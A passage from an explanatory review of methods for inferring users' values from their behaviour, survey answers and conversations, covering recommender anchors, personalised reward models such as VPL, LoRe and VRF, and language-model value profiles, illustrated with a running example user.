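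### Checking the result

To validate the model, Milli and colleagues checked whether its results matched their expectations. They expected every behaviour except opting out of notifications to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and a like to raise it more than a click. The final model met both expectations, but they had added its last link after seeing the previous model fail, so this is weak evidence that the model is valid. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching for complaints, but don't report doing either.

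One reason for doubt is that the model treats 20 seconds of attention as stronger evidence of value than a like, although the paper is motivated by the concern that people watch addictive videos out of temptation. With this anchor, "value" means something close to "unlike the things people reject on the spot", and someone absorbed in a tempting video is unlikely to ask for fewer like it. Ruth never marks her clips "see less often", so the anchor would probably classify them as valued even if she regretted them every morning.

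A later study compared behaviour on the same platform with what users said about their values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values expressed in posts. On average, users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the feed algorithm amplified.

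Reposts matched people's stated values more closely than replies did. The correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, while for replies it was −0.07 and 0.06. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to confront views they reject. The low correlations for replies cast doubt on the earlier model's figure of 0.93 for them, though the two studies measure different things. A user may value a post because it gives them something to argue with, even if it doesn't match their stated values. The engagement data came from only 149 people.

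### Why a mean and a spread need two anchors

Comparisons leave a gap that anchors can fill. As the section on choice models explained, asking Ruth which of two videos she prefers doesn't show whether she likes either. More is left open if a model also estimates how much judgements of each item vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each AI response a mean reward r and a spread s, which represents disagreement between people. The probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

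P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is 84 percent. The formula gives the same probabilities if we add the same number to every mean, or if we multiply every mean and spread by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the level of the rewards or the common scale of the means and spreads.

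Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors can determine both. Suppose judges also say whether each response is above a low bar τ₁ and a higher bar τ₂. The share who place it above a bar is Φ((r − τ)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the two shares converted back into standard deviations, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, let the bar for "worth watching" be 0 and the bar for "excellent" be 1. If 84 percent of viewers call a lecture worth watching and 50 percent call it excellent, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the lecture has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If 69 percent call a documentary worth watching and 50 percent call it excellent, it has the same mean but a spread of 2. Viewers asked to choose between the two would split evenly, which would not show that both are good or that opinions of the documentary vary twice as much.

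The numbers 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale, but the thresholds they mark must be the same for every item. If viewers have a stricter standard of "excellent" for lectures than for documentaries, the formulas will give the wrong mean, spread or both for lectures.

The method outperformed the other reward models that Fang and colleagues tested on four collections of comparisons where judges often disagreed. However, the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and the bars were cut-offs in those models' scores. The theorem concerns how often people's judgements would pass each bar, whereas a single score either passes or doesn't. So the experiments are good evidence that the extra labels improve predictions, but weaker evidence that the estimated means and spreads match people's judgements.

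### Experiments that ask people

The 2023 experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, described in the first section, used people's answers about what they would "ideally" want to read as its reference point. The main comparison covered the 2,504 participants for whom the "actual" and "ideal" models recommended different articles. Those who got the "ideal" article felt their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale). They also said they would pay more for the service ($2.19 a month against $1.84), though nobody had to pay. Everyone read the recommended article, including people who had turned it down, so the results don't just reflect who chose to read what.

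These effects may not be the same size in an ordinary feed, partly because Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten possible articles in part for the large differences between people's actual and ideal wishes for them. But their models were crude, with an average error of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, and better predictions might produce larger effects. A more basic limitation is that both the anchor and the outcomes were self-reported. Someone who believes they ought to read about personal finance may say that they ideally want to read an article about it, and then say that reading it made them better off. The experiment shows that one reflective answer can predict another given on the same day about one article.

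*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. The tweets, collected in February 2023, were the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users saw them in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

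Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. So what users clicked on differed from what they said they wanted mainly for political tweets, and a platform that switched between clicks and survey answers might see little change in how much users want the rest of their feed.

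Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-based timeline, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. This part of the study was exploratory, and users never had the new timeline as their feed. With more tweets to choose from, they might have picked civil ones from the other side.

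*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2025) lets people state what they want in their own words. A language model scores how well films match many simulated requests, and a faster model is trained to predict those scores. The system then combines the predicted match with an ordinary engagement score. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes looking for films with this system and eight minutes with only genre and decade filters. On seven-point scales, they rated the new system 5.4 for control and 5.7 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 and 4.9 for the filters. They marked 16 percent of its recommendations as interesting, compared with 14 percent for the filters, a difference that was not statistically significant.

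This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were few participants, they were probably film enthusiasts, and some were personal contacts of the researchers. They also judged the recommendations before watching the films. Someone who asks for slow Hungarian dramas may be very satisfied with the films recommended and never watch any of them, just as Ruth saved lectures that she hasn't opened.

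*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a much larger field experiment, with 9,386 social media users. It found effects on polarization, positive experiences and time spent on the platforms. But researchers chose the aims of the feeds it tested, such as reducing polarization. None of these experiments gave people a feed based on their own stated ideals for months and then checked whether they still endorsed the result.

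### Are answers closer to values than clicks?

Suppose again that g is how much more Ruth values a clip than a lecture, and b is the bias towards clips. Her viewing shows only that g + b = 1. The assistant now asks her to compare the two on the same scale, and she puts the lecture 2 units ahead. If she overstates her preference for lectures by an amount c, her answer shows only that g − c = −2. Many explanations fit both the viewing and the answer, including these:

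| Overstatement c | How much more she values clips, g | Bias towards clips, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Treating her answer as an anchor assumes that the first row is correct. In the last row, she values clips more, her viewing is unbiased, and only her answer is misleading. Asking the same question every week would not help if she overstated her preference by the same amount each time.

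One way to reduce self-presentation is to ask people about somebody else. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. Participants curated a feed for an invented person and found it more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement. This suggests that people's stated wish for quality is more than an attempt to look good. But details about the invented person's social life affected the choices, so participants may have picked what seemed suitable for that person rather than what they valued themselves. The study also excluded four people because they showed no gap between words and behaviour, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

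The wording of a question determines what it measures. Khambatta and colleagues asked how much people would "ideally" want to read an article, while the Twitter study asked whether they wanted to be shown similar tweets. *Bonsai* (2025) gives another example, "Is this worth your time". Ruth might ideally want to watch a lecture but not want the app to show her any, because she uses it to unwind. She might also think an hour of clips is well worth her time after a hard day. All three answers could be sincere, so a modeller who uses one of them as an anchor is choosing which to call her value.

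The timing of a person's answers also matters. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) asks whether a person's latest answer or an average over a day, week or year shows what they really want. In the paper's fictional meeting at a technology company, one executive wants to ask users now and then whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another wants users to review past activities and rate how well each fits their ideal self. A third objects that regret is an imperfect guide, since people never find out whether they would have regretted the alternative more.

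In the fictional meeting by Lyngs and colleagues, the first executive objects that people "don't want to live like saints". An ideal may describe a life that someone admires but would not want to lead. This may be why Khambatta and colleagues' participants chose the "ideal" article less often and enjoyed it less, though weakness of will would also explain that result. The second executive suggests asking how often the ideal self would do each activity, which could help. Ruth might answer that she wants lectures on three evenings a week and clips on four. She could not express that mixture by rating a single clip and a single lecture.

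There is good evidence that people know things about their own reactions that their records don't show. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), MovieLens members guessed how they would rate films. Their guesses predicted their later ratings better than all the machine signals combined, and adding the guesses to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. The most confident members were somewhat overoptimistic. Because the study tested the guesses against later ratings, it could not detect anything that inflated both, such as a wish to be someone who likes silent films.

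Most of the prompts in that study also went unanswered. Missing answers can bias an anchor even if every answer is honest. If Ruth answers the assistant's questions at breakfast and ignores them in the evening, the anchor will mostly reflect what she thinks at breakfast.

### Asking about second-order preferences

Despite these problems, Brown argues that a recommender could hardly serve people's second-order preferences without asking about them, because people with very different attitudes can have the same viewing record. Watching a video for a few seconds is also barely a decision.

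This is a strong argument against relying on viewing data. It is weaker against relying on behaviour such as setting screen-time limits, although setting a limit is close to answering a direct question, because someone has to offer the option first.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to asking Ruth directly, because her typed answers are behaviour too. Her answers can serve as a reference point only if we make the normative assumption that what she says about herself on reflection deserves to be believed. The best argument for asking her is that many people would accept this assumption more readily than the assumption that she values whatever she watches.

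Brown accepts that the benefits depend on asking the right questions, getting enough answers and changing the recommendations in response. Many users see little point in platforms' current controls, though they might respond differently to a system they could talk to.

A question can create the preference it is meant to measure. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She recognises her frustration, and comes to endorse her wish to be a painter, only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Her answer may be sincere and important to her, but it is poor evidence of what she wanted before the conversation. *Beyond expert users* (2026) includes a similar process in a test for AI agents, where simulated users form preferences about a product's features in response to what the agent does.

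Relying only on requests has the opposite problem, because people cannot ask for content that reflects something they have not yet discovered about themselves. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and a "sapphic" playlist. A recommender that relied on her requests might never have shown her these.

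Brown therefore suggests telling users what the system has noticed and asking them about it. An assistant might tell Ruth that she finishes nearly every clip about restoring old furniture and ask whether she would like to see more. She could then endorse or reject an interest she had never thought to mention.

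## Priors learned from other people

A new user may answer very few questions, so most methods learn from many users how people differ, then use the new user's short record to place that person among them. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. Each person's values have a prior, and the modeller estimates its mean and spread from everybody's data instead of choosing them by hand.

### Shrinkage towards the average

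Suppose a single number describes how much more a person values lectures than clips. Across all users it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Ruth's own record suggests a value of 2. If both the population and the noise in her record follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimate = population mean + w × (own data − population mean)

w = population variance / (population variance + noise variance)

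If a single answer has a noise variance of 4, w is 1/5 and the estimate is 0.4. Averaging sixteen independent answers of the same quality reduces the noise variance to 0.25, so w is 4/5 and the estimate is 1.6. Both estimates are pulled towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. With a noise variance of 4, it cuts the expected squared error across the population from 4 to 0.8. But people whose true value is 2 get an average estimate of 0.4, so the system consistently underrates their interest in lectures. Even for them, the expected squared error falls from 4 to 2.7. The error rises only for people more than about 2.45 standard deviations from the mean, who make up 1.4 percent of the population. In a model with 32 independent traits, though, about 37 percent of people would be that far from the mean on at least one trait.

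The result also depends on which population supplies the prior. If most users of Ruth's app prefer clips, giving a prior mean of −1, the estimate from her noisy record is −0.4, and the assistant concludes that she prefers clips even though her data point the other way. A prior from university students, with a mean of 1, would give 1.2. Her record is too short to show which group she resembles, so the choice of population is largely an assumption.

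Adding users doesn't separate values from choice bias either. If autoplay pushes everyone towards clips by the same amount, a population mean learned from viewing data includes that bias.

### A latent vector for each user

People differ in more than one respect, so personalised reward models usually describe each user by a list of numbers, or latent vector. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early design, known as VPL. An encoder takes several comparisons from one user and produces a mean and a variance for each number in the user's latent vector, z. The reward model takes z as an extra input when it scores a response, so the same response can get different scores for different users.

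Training adjusts both parts to maximise

E_h [ E_z log P(chosen over rejected | z) − κ × KL( q(z | D_h) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

D_h is the set of comparisons from user h, and q(z | D_h) is the encoder's distribution for that user. P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the user's actual choice, given the personal scores. E_z averages over that user's comparisons and vectors drawn from q, and E_h averages over users. N(0, I) is the prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. KL measures how far q is from the prior, and κ sets the weight on that distance.

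The last term produces shrinkage. In one dimension, with mean μ and variance σ², it equals

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

In the example with a population mean of 0, Ruth's noisy record gives a posterior with mean 0.4 and variance 0.8, and the KL divergence is 0.09. Her clearer record gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2, and the KL divergence is 1.68. Training will therefore place her far from the average only if that makes her choices much easier to predict.

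Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In one task, different users wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. An ordinary reward model averaged their preferences and sent the robot to the wrong place, while VPL inferred each user's goal. In a language task, one simulated user judged responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty. VPL correctly predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 50 percent for a shared reward model. However, the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, and no shared model can beat chance when two equally represented users always disagree.

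Poddar and colleagues also found that the scale of the learned rewards varied widely between users, because comparisons don't determine it. They replaced each score with the average probability that the option would beat other options, which lies between 0 and 1. This shared range helps when training one system for many users, but it is a convention and doesn't measure how much each person cares.

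### Posterior collapse

The encoder can fail by giving every user the same distribution over z, which is called posterior collapse. The reward model's output then no longer depends on z, and the system applies one shared reward model to everyone. Kim and Kim (2026) report this failure for VPL in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

They suggest two reasons why the reward model learns to ignore z. Human comparisons are noisy and hard to compress into a short vector, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model also sees the full text of both responses, which is often enough to predict the choice. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder can reduce the KL term to zero by outputting the prior for every user.

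Kim and Kim check for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences. A working encoder should give the two users different outputs. In their successful runs, the encoder reversed the sign of the mean and kept the variance about the same, while a collapsed encoder gave both users the same output. Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to reverse the mean and preserve the variance in this way, and also changes how z enters the reward model.

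They also count active dimensions, those whose mean varies noticeably with the comparisons the encoder receives. With a language model of three billion parameters and simulated users, they found:

| Method | Accuracy, two kinds of user | Active dimensions | Accuracy, four kinds of user | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 62.3% | – | 57.1% | – |
| VPL | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
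| SPL | 63.3% | 93% | 61.6% | 82% |

With four kinds of user, VPL collapsed at all three settings of κ that Kim and Kim tried. Weakening the penalty did not prevent collapse, since at the lowest setting VPL also collapsed with two kinds of user. In the two-user columns where 88 percent of VPL's dimensions were active, its accuracy was almost the same as the shared model's. A vector can therefore vary from user to user without containing much useful information about their preferences.

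Collapse can also be hard to distinguish from a correct result. If users had the same preferences, or if their comparisons contained no information about their differences, the correct posterior for every user would be the prior. Kim and Kim could rule this out because they had built differences into their simulated users, an advantage that a developer working with real users doesn't have.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

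*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design. It learns a small set of reward functions, called a basis, from all users together, and gives each user a weight for every function. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If one function scores a lecture 6 and another scores it 2, the lecture's reward for a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 is 5.

For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and finds the weights that best fit the user's few comparisons. Other people therefore influence the estimate by determining which reward functions are available. The fitting rule has no term that pulls the new user's weights towards the average, so a handful of noisy comparisons can produce extreme weights. If the user cares about something that no combination of the basis functions represents, LoRe will still describe them as a mixture of what other people care about.

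*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a new user's vector by averaging the vectors of existing users who liked some of the same responses, or who are linked to the new user through such people. It gives more weight to those whose predicted preferences best match the new user's answers. The method assumes that people who agree on a few responses will agree on others, and this assumption is least reliable for someone with no close match.

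Neither method represents its uncertainty about a user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which combines an encoder with a shared basis. VRF turns each comparison into a bell curve over the user's position, then combines the curves, giving narrower ones more weight. Each basis function also has a bell curve, and the user's weight on that function depends on how close its curve is to the user's combined curve.

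VRF's prior is a mixture of the basis curves, so it pulls estimates of users' preferences towards common types instead of a single average. This could suit populations with several distinct groups, but the estimate for a person whose values lie between the types may be pulled towards one of them.

VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the basis functions disagree. If m is the weighted average difference in reward between two responses, and s² is the variance of that difference across the basis functions, the probability of choosing the better one is

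P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8)))

Suppose Ruth has equal weights on two functions, one favouring a lecture by 3 and the other opposing it by 1. Then m = 1 and s² = 4, and the correction lowers the probability that she picks the lecture from 73 percent to 65 percent. But s² would be just as large if it were certain that she cared equally about both things, so the correction treats mixed values as if they were uncertain.

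In tests on PRISM, a collection of real people's judgements of chatbot responses, VRF predicted 61.8 percent of choices correctly, compared with 60.1 percent for a shared Bradley-Terry model. The reliability of its probabilities improved more, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. However, that gap grew slightly on one version of a dataset of judgements about summaries.

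### Axes with no meaning of their own

It is tempting to read a user's weights as a profile, with one number for learning, say, and another for fun. But, as with enrichment and temptation, a modeller can transform the basis and everyone's weights together without changing any prediction. In this example, the first new axis is the sum of the old ones and the second is their difference:

| | Original axes | New axes |
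|---|---|---|
| The lecture's scores | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| The clip's scores | 1 and 4 | 5 and −3 |
| Ruth's weights | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Reward for the lecture | 7 | 7 |
| Reward for the clip | 6 | 6 |

On the original axes, Ruth's first weight is twice her second, and on the new ones it is three times as large. No choice she makes could favour either description. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give the general rule. If V is the basis and w a user's weights, then for any invertible matrix R,

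(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

The data can therefore determine the reward Vw that a user gives each response, but not the separate axes. LoRe's limits on the weights rule out many transformations but not all, because more extreme basis functions with more moderate weights can give the same rewards. VPL's prior doesn't fix the axes either, since a bell curve with equal variance in every dimension is unchanged by rotation.

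Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret the whole reward direction instead of individual axes. They compare it with directions for named concepts such as fluency, derived from example texts written by a language model. The results of this comparison depend partly on which model writes the examples. When two language models wrote examples for the same six concepts, the average similarity between the resulting directions was 0.67, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. For repetition it was −0.25, so even the sign of the reward direction's similarity to that concept depends on the model used.

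### Swapping in another person's direction

In Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. They penalise large deviations, which has the same effect as a bell-curve prior centred on the shared weights. They can then predict a user's unseen choices with the user's own weights, the shared weights, or weights fitted to somebody else. If the personal part captures something about Ruth, her own weights should predict her choices better than a stranger's would.

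The advantage from personalisation was 40 percentage points on invented users with built-in differences, but approximately zero on PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real judgements. The method beat the original reward model by 3 points on Community Alignment, but removing every personal deviation left its accuracy almost unchanged. A developer who compared only the full method with the original model might have credited personalisation with an improvement that came entirely from a better shared direction. Similarly, VRF's lead of 1.7 points over a shared model on PRISM doesn't show that its personal weights caused the gain.

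Eldagla and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the null result. Removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, and neither did restricting the analysis to users with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 new users, personal weights fitted to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never did better than the population direction. With five comparisons, the personal weights were right 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent for the population direction.

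They also gave two groups of users opposite artificial preferences over the real PRISM responses. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method can find a strong difference of this kind with about fifteen comparisons per user. It could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that a linear direction can't represent. Even with the artificial preferences, it matched only about half of the users to their own direction. The result is good evidence against a large, easily recovered personal effect in these datasets, but it is not evidence that people share the same values.

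While preparing the comparison with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in its released code. The code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which response was rejected. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's accuracy on unseen choices from about 98 percent to about 59 percent. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers attribute the higher published accuracies to this error.

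### Inferring values from survey answers

Comparisons of chatbot responses may be a poor source of information about values, because people also judge responses by their accuracy, length and style. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers instead. Its encoder, based on VPL with Kim and Kim's protection against collapse, turns a person's answers into a distribution over 32 numbers. *VISTA* then adjusts the mean of this distribution to fit the answers more closely, with a penalty for moving far from the first estimate.

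The main test used American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The encoder received about 130 answers from each of 848 people and predicted their other answers. It was right 78.9 percent of the time with the person's own vector, 72.7 percent with no personal information and 70.2 percent with another respondent's vector. LoRe's design also passed the swap test on this data, as a person's own weights did 6.3 points better than another person's. The difference from the chatbot datasets is therefore probably due more to the evidence than to the method. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA's encoder had an advantage of only 2 points when given 18 answers about those beliefs.

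VISTA then uses the inferred vector to adjust the internal activity of a language model, so that its answers resemble the person's. This step loses much of the information. The adjusted model predicted 64.9 percent of the World Values Survey answers, fewer than the encoder system had predicted with no information about the person. The language model has its own prior about people, discussed in the next section.

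Xu and colleagues also report how well the adjusted model predicts answers that differ from the most common one, which is a direct test of how it treats unusual views:

| Survey | Share of answers with a minority view | Accuracy on those answers | Gain from personalisation | Change on majority-view answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 27% | 40.7% | +6.4 points | −0.3 points |
| PrimeX | 38% | 24.4% | +11.2 points | −3.7 points |

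Personalisation helped most where people disagreed with the majority. But the model still did worse than a coin toss on minority views, even though nearly all the questions had only two possible answers. It would be much more accurate for people with conventional opinions than for people without them.

A survey also measures only what people say. Xu and colleagues note that stated values are modestly and unevenly related to behaviour. Their encoder's success shows that some of a person's answers predict others, which could reflect shared values or a consistent way of presenting oneself.

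### Choosing what to ask and when to stop

A system that represents its uncertainty can look for the questions that would reduce it most. Suppose an assistant thinks Ruth is equally likely to be one of two kinds of user. If 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other would say yes to a question, her answer provides 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the 1 bit needed to know which kind she is. If the shares were 60 and 40 percent, it would provide only 0.03 bits.

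Good questions also lose value as answers accumulate. If Ruth says yes to the first question, a second one that divides the two kinds equally well is worth 0.21 bits. After another yes, a third is worth 0.03 bits, about 6 percent of the first question's value. A rule that stopped when the next question was worth less than 10 percent of the first would end the interview after two questions.

The 2024 paper on VPL used the encoder's uncertainty to select comparisons in this way. In its simulated robot tasks, the selected comparisons matched the performance of random ones with half as many questions.

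Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, plan the comparisons before the user answers any. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as elements of an image's style. For one feature, the information in a choice between two options is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The most informative pair would therefore differ greatly in the feature but leave the person almost undecided. The planner can't know p in advance, because it depends on the preferences it is trying to learn, so Schacht and colleagues treat all options as equally likely choices. Their method needed fewer comparisons than random selection to personalise an image generator, in tests that included a language model standing in for the user.

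VISTA chooses its questions one at a time. After each answer, it updates the person's distribution and estimates how much each remaining question would help predict a set of target answers. It stops when the highest estimate falls below a set fraction of the first question's. On the World Values Survey, it used an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions and kept about 94 percent of the accuracy gained from using all of them. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, kept 31 percent under its usual stopping rule.

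The 94 percent is a share of a small gain, since Xu and colleagues' comparisons with the standard test imply that the full questionnaire improved accuracy by about three percentage points. On PrimeX, VISTA kept 62.5 percent of the gain with roughly a quarter of the questions.

The stopping rule uses an estimate of how much the model would learn from further questions, which depends on the population it was trained on. If Ruth is neither of the two kinds of user in the example, the assistant will still be almost certain after two yeses that she is one of them, and it will stop asking. Xu and colleagues suggest checking how well a person's answers fit the patterns found in other people, and asking more questions when the fit is poor.

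## Language models that infer values from conversations

The methods in the last section describe Ruth with a list of numbers. A language model can instead read her record and write a description, such as "Ruth wants to learn from lectures but is too tired to start one in the evening". The hidden variable is then text, which needs no fixed set of dimensions and which Ruth can read and correct.

In principle, the inference still multiplies a prior by a likelihood, but both now come from what the language model learned about people from its training text. Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of *Middlemarch*. She may be deciding whether to read it or trying to avoid reading it. If both kinds of people would send the same message, the model's description of her depends entirely on its prior.

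Nobody wrote that prior down, but a developer can probe it in several ways:

- Give the model an empty record, ask for many descriptions, and count which values appear.
- Change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the user's country, and see whether the description changes.
- Infer the values of many people and compare the average with the average from a trusted questionnaire. If the prior and the likelihood are both right, the two averages should match, even though the estimates for individuals contain errors.

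*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports that a language model that had read people's conversations overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition, compared with their own questionnaire answers. The model's prior may not be the only cause, because people may talk less about tradition with a chatbot. A language model also doesn't literally multiply probabilities, so different probes may not reveal one consistent prior.

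### ChatGPT's memories

ChatGPT already keeps a written model of this kind for many of its users, in short notes called memories that it can draw on in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from 80 people, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories without being asked, judging by a search of users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". A larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, covered 12,112 memories from 766 users and put the share at 99.4 percent. A language model did the labelling in that audit, and Garimella warns that the results may contain errors.

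Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52 percent of the memories, but this figure includes memories that only repeated what the user had written. Almost three quarters of the psychological memories recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. A language model acting as judge rated 77 percent of all memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana".

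A memory can accurately record what someone said and still be a poor model of their values. If ChatGPT stored "User wants to become a serious reader", it would be repeating what Ruth said. But the note would look the same whether she had held this aim for years, felt inspired for one evening, or only answered a question about her goals. It would also look the same after she lost interest.

### Value profiles

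Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much useful information a written description retains. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect some of a person's ratings, such as which chatbot responses they consider toxic.
2. Ask a language model, the encoder, to describe values that would explain the ratings. One such profile included "High tolerance for offensive language".
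3. Give the profile and a new item to a second language model, the decoder, which never sees the original ratings. It assigns a probability to each possible answer.
4. Compare these probabilities with the person's actual answer.

Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder untrained, partly to keep the profiles understandable.

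The measure of information is how much a description of the person improves the decoder's predictions. If the decoder gives the actual answer a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The information in a description is the average loss without it minus the average loss with it. In this invented example, the decoder gives every actual answer the same probability:

| What the decoder knows about the person | Probability given to the actual answer | Loss | Information |
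|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Their earlier ratings | 60% | 0.74 bits | 0.26 bits |
| A profile written from those ratings | 57% | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

Sorensen and colleagues report that the profile keeps more than 70 percent of the information in the ratings for each of their four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. In the moral dataset, though, each "rater" was a named value, right or duty instead of a person.

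The percentage is a share of what this decoder could learn from the ratings, and that total may be small. The percentage depends on which model writes the profile. The figures above are for profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Profiles by two smaller models did not significantly improve predictions on the toxicity data.

Sorensen and colleagues checked whether the words in a profile affect the predictions in a sensible way. They took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and asked another language model to match each profile to its prediction. In one example, about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty. The model matched 80 to 96 percent of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

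They also tried assigning each person to one of a few shared profiles. On the toxicity and political opinion data, eight shared profiles predicted people's answers about as well as individual ones. So the individual profiles there mostly captured which of a few types each person belonged to.

Several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may select among them arbitrarily. For example, if Ruth rates a crude joke as acceptable, she may care about free speech or just find the joke funny. The researchers suggest letting people edit their profiles. Ruth's edits would be evidence of what she endorses, which her ratings may not show.

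### From observations to motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's motives from recordings of their computer screens. One language model turns the screenshots into factual observations, such as "she asked for a more theoretical draft, then called it pretentious". Another groups each day's observations and writes an "insight" for each group, which is a claim about the motive behind it. It then groups insights from different days in the same way to produce broader ones. Each final insight lists the contexts it applies to and links to the evidence for it.

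One observation can support several insights. Suppose Ruth closes a lecture after two minutes. She has given up on difficult things on other evenings, so closing the lecture could suggest that she avoids effort when tired. She also sampled five other lectures that day, so it could also suggest that she is choosing carefully.

The model's instructions are to look for observations that recur, contradict each other or are in tension, so it will probably find inner conflict in almost anyone's week. According to one insight, a participant aspired to engage deeply with academic material but relied on AI when short of time. That describes an unmet ideal, but someone happy to leave the reading to AI might produce much the same recording.

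Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves, giving 174 ratings. Half of the statements were insights and half came from an existing system that mostly reports facts and habits. On a scale from −3 to 3, the insights averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, compared with −0.37 for the other statements. The insights scored lower on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people, the study can't show that the two methods are equally accurate.

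In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on insights scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For someone preparing a research presentation, the agent with insights proposed a practice session with questions from a simulated committee, while the agent without them proposed an outline.

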